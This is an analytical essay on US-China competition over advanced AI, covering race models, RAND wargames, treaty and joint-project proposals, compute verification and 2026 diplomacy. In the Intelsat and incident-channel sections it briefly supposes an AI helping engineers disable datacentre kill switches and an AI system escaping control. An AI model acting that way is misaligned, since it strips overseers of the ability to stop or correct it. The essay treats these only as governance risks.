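Tan assumes that the follower's share is about zero because a superintelligent AI would let its owner dominate every field. The evidence so far suggests otherwise, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American models, partly by using techniques and outputs obtained from the leaders. Abraham and colleagues note that being second could even become an advantage if the follower can learn from the leader's efforts, and that China may be focusing on using AI widely while the United States focuses on building the best models. Sudden recursive self-improvement could still leave the follower with nothing later.

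Giving the follower a modest share of the prize does not end the race in Tan's model. When *π* is 0.9, the prize needed to make leading worthwhile rises from 11 to about 19 if the follower gets 20 per cent, and to 56 if it gets 40 per cent. The suicide region disappears only when the share reaches about 48 per cent. The premise that the follower gets nothing can therefore be quite wrong without greatly changing the result.

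In another respect, the premise understates what the follower stands to lose. Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but in the equations a follower with no share gets 0 if the leader's AI is safe. If domination counted as a loss of 800, following would be worth −820 in the earlier example, and a state would deploy even an AI with no value of its own, for a payoff of −110, if that kept its rival from winning.

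The model leaves out nuclear weapons. A follower whose missile submarines survived could still do enormous damage to a leader that tried to dominate it, so the follower's loss might be much smaller than 800. If Fearon is right to doubt that AGI would make a disarming strike reliable, a trailing nuclear power has less reason to rush than either version of the model implies. Protecting those submarines would then reduce the pressure to deploy unsafe AI as well as the pressure to attack.

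Tan's own two remedies change the payoffs directly. The first is a treaty to share the benefits of AGI, so that being second is nearly as good as being first. This runs into the commitment problem again, because the winner would have to honour the treaty after gaining the power to ignore it. The second requires developers to put up collateral, which they forfeit if they deploy AI without an independent safety certificate. To produce the socially best decision in a two-state race, the collateral would have to be twice the damage the catastrophe would do to each state, which Tan accepts is impossible. A smaller sum would still help, and in the example, collateral of 500 would raise the threshold from 11 to 67. A regulator could impose this on a company, but somebody would have to hold a superpower's collateral and be able to refuse to return it.

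### Officials in an invented crisis

Mathematical models assume that governments calculate correctly and agree on what they are calculating. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises examine how people reason when they are uncertain and short of time. According to a RAND report on one of the scenarios, participants play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group must recommend a response.

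Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs in one year, each about two hours long, covering nine scenarios and taking more than 1,400 hours of players' time in total. That is about 13 players per run. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the number of runs has since reached the hundreds.

The scenario closest to a first-strike problem is "Two Moonshots", which *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes after six runs. American intelligence first tells the players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a threshold that it says amounts to AGI. The players must decide whether to believe either claim.

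The players' recommendations depended on what they thought was at stake. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China less stable. Players who cared most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up their own country's. Those who emphasised the dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

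This matches the RAND models well. The players were in effect arguing about the size of the advantage of being first (*A* − *B*) and of the shared danger (*c*), and they divided much as Abraham and colleagues would predict. It also suggests that Clark's trap is easier to escape than it looks, because telling officials about the dangers of AI has a different effect from telling them that the winner will dominate. But the players were not assigned these beliefs at random, and those who already favoured confronting China may have found it easier to believe in a first-mover advantage.

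The players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a developer's AGI would bring a durable advantage. That may be the most useful finding, because the models treat this advantage as known, while real officials would have to estimate it within days. Many players favoured more investment, looser energy regulation and giving AI companies access to classified data. A Chinese observer could see all of these steps as the start of an American race.

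Predd and colleagues' game has no Chinese team. Its designers decide what China does, so the game can show how Americans might react to a Chinese project, but not whether China would start one or how it would respond to an American one. The players also recommend a course of action without having to face its consequences.

Games with players on both sides have tended to be more violent. Sabotage was common in the two games Abecassis took part in, and Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. These results are closer to Root's equilibrium than to Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war.

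The difference may arise because the games' designers tell players that superintelligence is close and matters enormously, and a player who refused to believe this would spoil the exercise. Real leaders don't have to believe it, and Rendall and colleagues expect that many won't. The games are therefore better evidence of what governments might do if they were convinced that superintelligence was close and mattered enormously than of how likely war is now.

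## Plans for international control of advanced AI

Governments convinced that superintelligence was close could also agree on limits before any of them pulled ahead. They could ban further work on it, build it together, or let companies build it and allow foreigners to own shares. The leading country would have to give up its lead under a ban and share control in a joint project. It would give up least under foreign shareholding, since it would mainly have to share the profits.

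### A treaty to halt work on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades. All of them work at MIRI, and David Abecassis also criticised MAIM's red lines.

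Their main limit is on the computation used to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetical steps that a chip performs:

- Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor it.
- Smaller training runs would need neither.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have forbidden DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, because training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They set low limits because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

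These limits would soon fail if research continued. Each year, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. After four years at that rate, a training run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that had needed 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would therefore also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues write that they are not excited about restricting research and want the ban to be as narrow as possible.

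In the earlier example of a shift in power, B would have no reason to attack if the treaty held, because A would not become stronger. But B would have to consider how fast A could advance if the treaty collapsed. The draft leaves existing chips in place, and Scher and colleagues concede that a country could then break out of the treaty quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. The United States has more advanced chips than China, so a sudden collapse would probably favour the United States. China would therefore have reason to react quickly to any sign that the United States was about to leave.

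Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead by joining the agreement. They argue that it should join anyway, because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable and no country can remove this risk alone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A president who put the risk at 1 per cent, or who expected American safety research to reduce it in time, would find the agreement much less attractive. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence and openness.

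Waiting makes control harder, however. They wanted to stop before anyone trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because once such a model existed, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how developers trained them. If Davidson is right that AI has already doubled the speed of research at Anthropic, limits on training alone are probably no longer enough.

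### Checking that the other side complies

Verification would begin with chips because they are expensive, specialised and made by few factories. Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. They could compare sales records and compulsory declarations with electricity use, intelligence reports and tips from whistleblowers, and demand to inspect suspicious sites. New chips would be easier to account for because inspectors could follow them from the factory. Outside monitored facilities, nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 H100s. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

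Inspectors would then have to determine what the chips were doing. Traffic between chips is a useful clue, because thousands of chips exchange data continuously when a company trains a large model, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in much smaller groups. Reinforcement learning makes this clue less reliable, because a model trained this way spends much of its time generating answers, as it would for customers.

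Scher and colleagues hope that chips will eventually contain tamper-resistant devices that report how the chips are being used. This technology is at an early stage, and an owner could refuse to install the necessary software. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to datacentres. Today they could count the chips in a known building and monitor their use, but they could not check chips they had not found.

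Inspectors might also learn commercial and military secrets. Unlike the survey that Baruch proposed in 1946, inspections would reveal few new targets, because large datacentres are already visible from space. But inspectors could learn much more about the software inside them.

### What could escape detection

How much a hidden group of chips matters depends on its size. The table shows how long a training run would take if each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half an H100's maximum speed in a common low-precision format. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is roughly the scale used to train the largest models of 2025.

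| Hidden chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 198 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

A thousand chips would cost about $31 million and use between one and two megawatts of electricity, no more than many ordinary factories. They could exceed the treaty's strictest limit in under two weeks, but would need three years to match the largest training runs of 2025. Small violations would therefore be hard to prevent, but they would not be very dangerous in themselves as long as superintelligence needed far more computation than the treaty allowed.

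A hundred thousand chips would be a serious threat and much harder to hide. But by the figures Stewart cites, the chips smuggled to China were worth $3 billion, enough to buy about 96,000 H100s. Inspectors would have to find most of those chips before either government could rely on the treaty.

Secret research could make even small clusters dangerous. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, one chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to worry about ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor. A single breakthrough could be worse because it might come without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by itself worth about two years of progress.

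The main protection against secret research is that few people can do it. Scher and colleagues put the number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect secret work. If a secret project employed 200 researchers, each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be 87 per cent. If AI did most of the work and the project needed only 20 people, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Automated research could therefore make researchers less likely to expose a secret project at the time when governments most need them to.

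### Would enforcement still rest on sabotage?

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a halt needs a credible response to cheating. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but countries could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements.

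The threat would still be clearer than under MAIM, because both sides would know that large unmonitored datacentres were forbidden, and inspectors could often find one before anyone had trained a dangerous model there. A violator would also lose more than its project, because other states could cut off its trade and chip supply and abandon their own restraint. This partly answers the RAND objection that a state has no reason to stop if the only penalty is being stopped.

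Threats of force would be most credible against smaller countries. If the United States and China agreed that a third country was building a forbidden datacentre, they could threaten it with far less risk of nuclear war than if they threatened each other. At first, the two would be the only members of the treaty's governing council, so no higher authority could make either of them comply. If one cheated, the other could leave the treaty, race or attempt sabotage. A treaty between nuclear powers could make sabotage rarer and its causes clearer, but it would not entirely replace the threat of sabotage.

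### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

The United States might prefer to keep building AGI and reassure other countries by sharing control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), an unfinished proposal from a research organisation, describes a project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. Intelsat members' votes were roughly proportional to their investment. The United States dominated the consortium at first, and other countries gained influence later.

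The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. They would ban the most advanced training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the project's work. They would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A large lead would let them slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking them.

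The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the other eight founders could therefore block an American plan. Half of the datacentres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the datacentres. If the technology allowed, the founders would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among themselves, so that nobody could run it unless two-thirds of them agreed.

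These safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. A kill switch is in effect sabotage that the owner has agreed to in advance. It could stop a datacentre without a missile or a secret intrusion, and everyone would know beforehand who could use it. But it would be useless if the United States had a hidden copy of the model, or if the AI helped American engineers disable the switch.

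Forethought lists several reasons the United States might accept these limits. Its allies would share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee its supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, and some countries might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on datacentres if the United States went ahead alone. American leaders would find such threats more believable if they expected an intelligence explosion. But Forethought thinks they are more likely to see AI as a change on the scale of electricity or the internet, which would make them less willing to share control.

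China would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. China could join later, and Taiwan is left out of the founding group to make that easier. Countries outside the project that stopped training advanced models would get cheap access to AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a 10 per cent stake reserved for countries in good standing. Half of that stake would be divided equally and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, China's share would be about 0.9 per cent of the project.

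China would get very little in exchange for giving up its own attempt at AGI. It could buy more shares, but it would have no kill switch, and the promise to respect its sovereignty would be subject to the commitment problem. Larger training runs and combined allied resources could also increase the American lead that China fears. Forethought recognises that excluding China could lead to racing or conflict, but considers a project run by the United Nations less feasible.

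Intelsat's history is not encouraging on this point, since the Soviet Union and its allies built a competing network, Intersputnik. The United States could also safely let other countries gain influence over Intelsat gradually, because a few years of running satellites gave it no permanent power over them. Forethought would delay the permanent arrangements for AGI until as late as five years after AGI is built. By then, the United States might be strong enough to ignore the other members.

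### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership of AGI companies internationally through ordinary shares. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could invest in them. Investors from strategic rivals such as China could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The companies would probably be American, though the plan could work in any country capable of developing AGI.

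Foreign owners would need protection from the host government. The United States would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the companies, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell. The companies could place some datacentres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. Bostrom also suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys. The datacentres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval, so it would take two-thirds of them to stop the project.

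Shared ownership might calm rivals because they would receive part of the profits even if an American company won, they would have some influence over what it built, and a government or a wealthy elite that owned shares would lose money by sabotaging the company. Bostrom thinks a visible, growing investment might reassure people more than a vague expectation that everyone will eventually benefit from AI.

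A shareholding country's influence could be quite small. In one version of the plan, some shares carry a thousand times as many votes as others. Suppose the founders own 1 per cent of the company in shares with 1,000 votes each, and all other shares carry one vote. A country that owned 20 per cent of the company in ordinary shares would get a fifth of the profits but less than 2 per cent of the votes.

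A fifth of the profits might not be enough either. In Tan's model of the AGI race, a share of that size did little to stop states from deploying unsafe AI. Dividends would also do little to reassure a government that expected the US military to use the company's AI against it.

Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that rivals might pursue their own projects even if they had invested heavily and trusted the United States to respect their property, and that shareholding is "certainly not enough" at present to make them stop. He thinks shareholding might make them hurry less, and could persuade them to step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of losing control of AI. The host government might also refuse to export the best models. American officials can already block foreign investments on security grounds, so a large Chinese stake would need a considerable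 change in policy.

He argues that the alternatives would be worse or would never happen. Nationalising the American companies would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people from ownership and give rivals even more reason to build their own AGI. An organisation like Intelsat would need a treaty and enormous public funding, whereas the present system already resembles open investment in some respects. Under his plan, American companies would keep their independence and gain access to capital, and the US government would collect most of the tax. The plan is therefore the easiest for the leading country to accept, but it does the least to limit what that country could do with its AI.

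In 2019 Bostrom argued that only effective global governance could reliably remove the option of a safe first strike. Open investment relies on property rights and self-interest, and provides no authority that could make a great power cooperate. The two positions are compatible, because Bostrom first considered what would stabilise the world and later what governments might adopt in time. He calls it prudent to develop second-best options, and would add arms-control agreements or non-aggression pacts if states would sign them. He intends open investment for the period before full superintelligence, when the danger of a preventive attack may be greatest.

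In one version, which is closer to his earlier argument, the United States could license a single company, ban its domestic competitors and press other countries to ban theirs. Foreigners could own part of that company, but an American monopoly would still prevent everyone else from building AGI. A government that feared American dominance would need the shares to make up for losing its own chance to compete.

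### What the United States and China have agreed

None of these plans is under official negotiation. Diplomacy between the US and China has so far focused on avoiding misunderstandings. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The talks did not cover export controls on chips, although a treaty's inspectors would have to count chips.

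President Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House four days later. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither country made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government confirmed both agreements in nearly identical words but kept the term "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

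CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications. The Trump-Xi summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) judges that the summit left competition over technology unresolved.

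In November Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his remarks and notes that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those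 it rents in foreign datacentres. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

If a datacentre failed or an AI system escaped control, an incident channel could let the government concerned explain what had happened before its rival assumed the worst. Human involvement might stop a faulty system from starting a war. But neither measure would ease the fears that lead to preventive war.

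| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue on AI | Both governments have agreed to it | No |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed, with its use still undefined | No |
| Human involvement in major military action | Understanding described by Bessent | No |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | Proposed | Not directly, on the aims announced so far |
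| American ban on superintelligence | Bill in Congress | Yes, in the United States |

### Britain, the United Nations and Congress

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Disclosure and independent checks could be a first step towards verification. But the compact is still an aim rather than a treaty, and it would need American support. Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

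The United Nations has gone only slightly beyond the modest steps its advisers proposed in 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The two can help governments reach a shared view of the risks, which matters because a race is hard to stop if only one side believes in the danger. Neither has the power to inspect datacentres or restrict development, and the Assembly confined both to non-military matters. Bostrom thinks turning such efforts into something like the International Atomic Energy Agency could take years or decades.

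US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three other proposals in December. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the four proposals had become law by early December. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

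A ban that applied only in the United States would do little about a Chinese project, and Scher and colleagues estimate that it would use up the American lead in about six months. Domestic law still matters for any international plan, because an American president cannot credibly promise that private companies will stay below a limit without the legal power to inspect their datacentres and enforce the limit. The current bills are the most direct attempt to provide that power.
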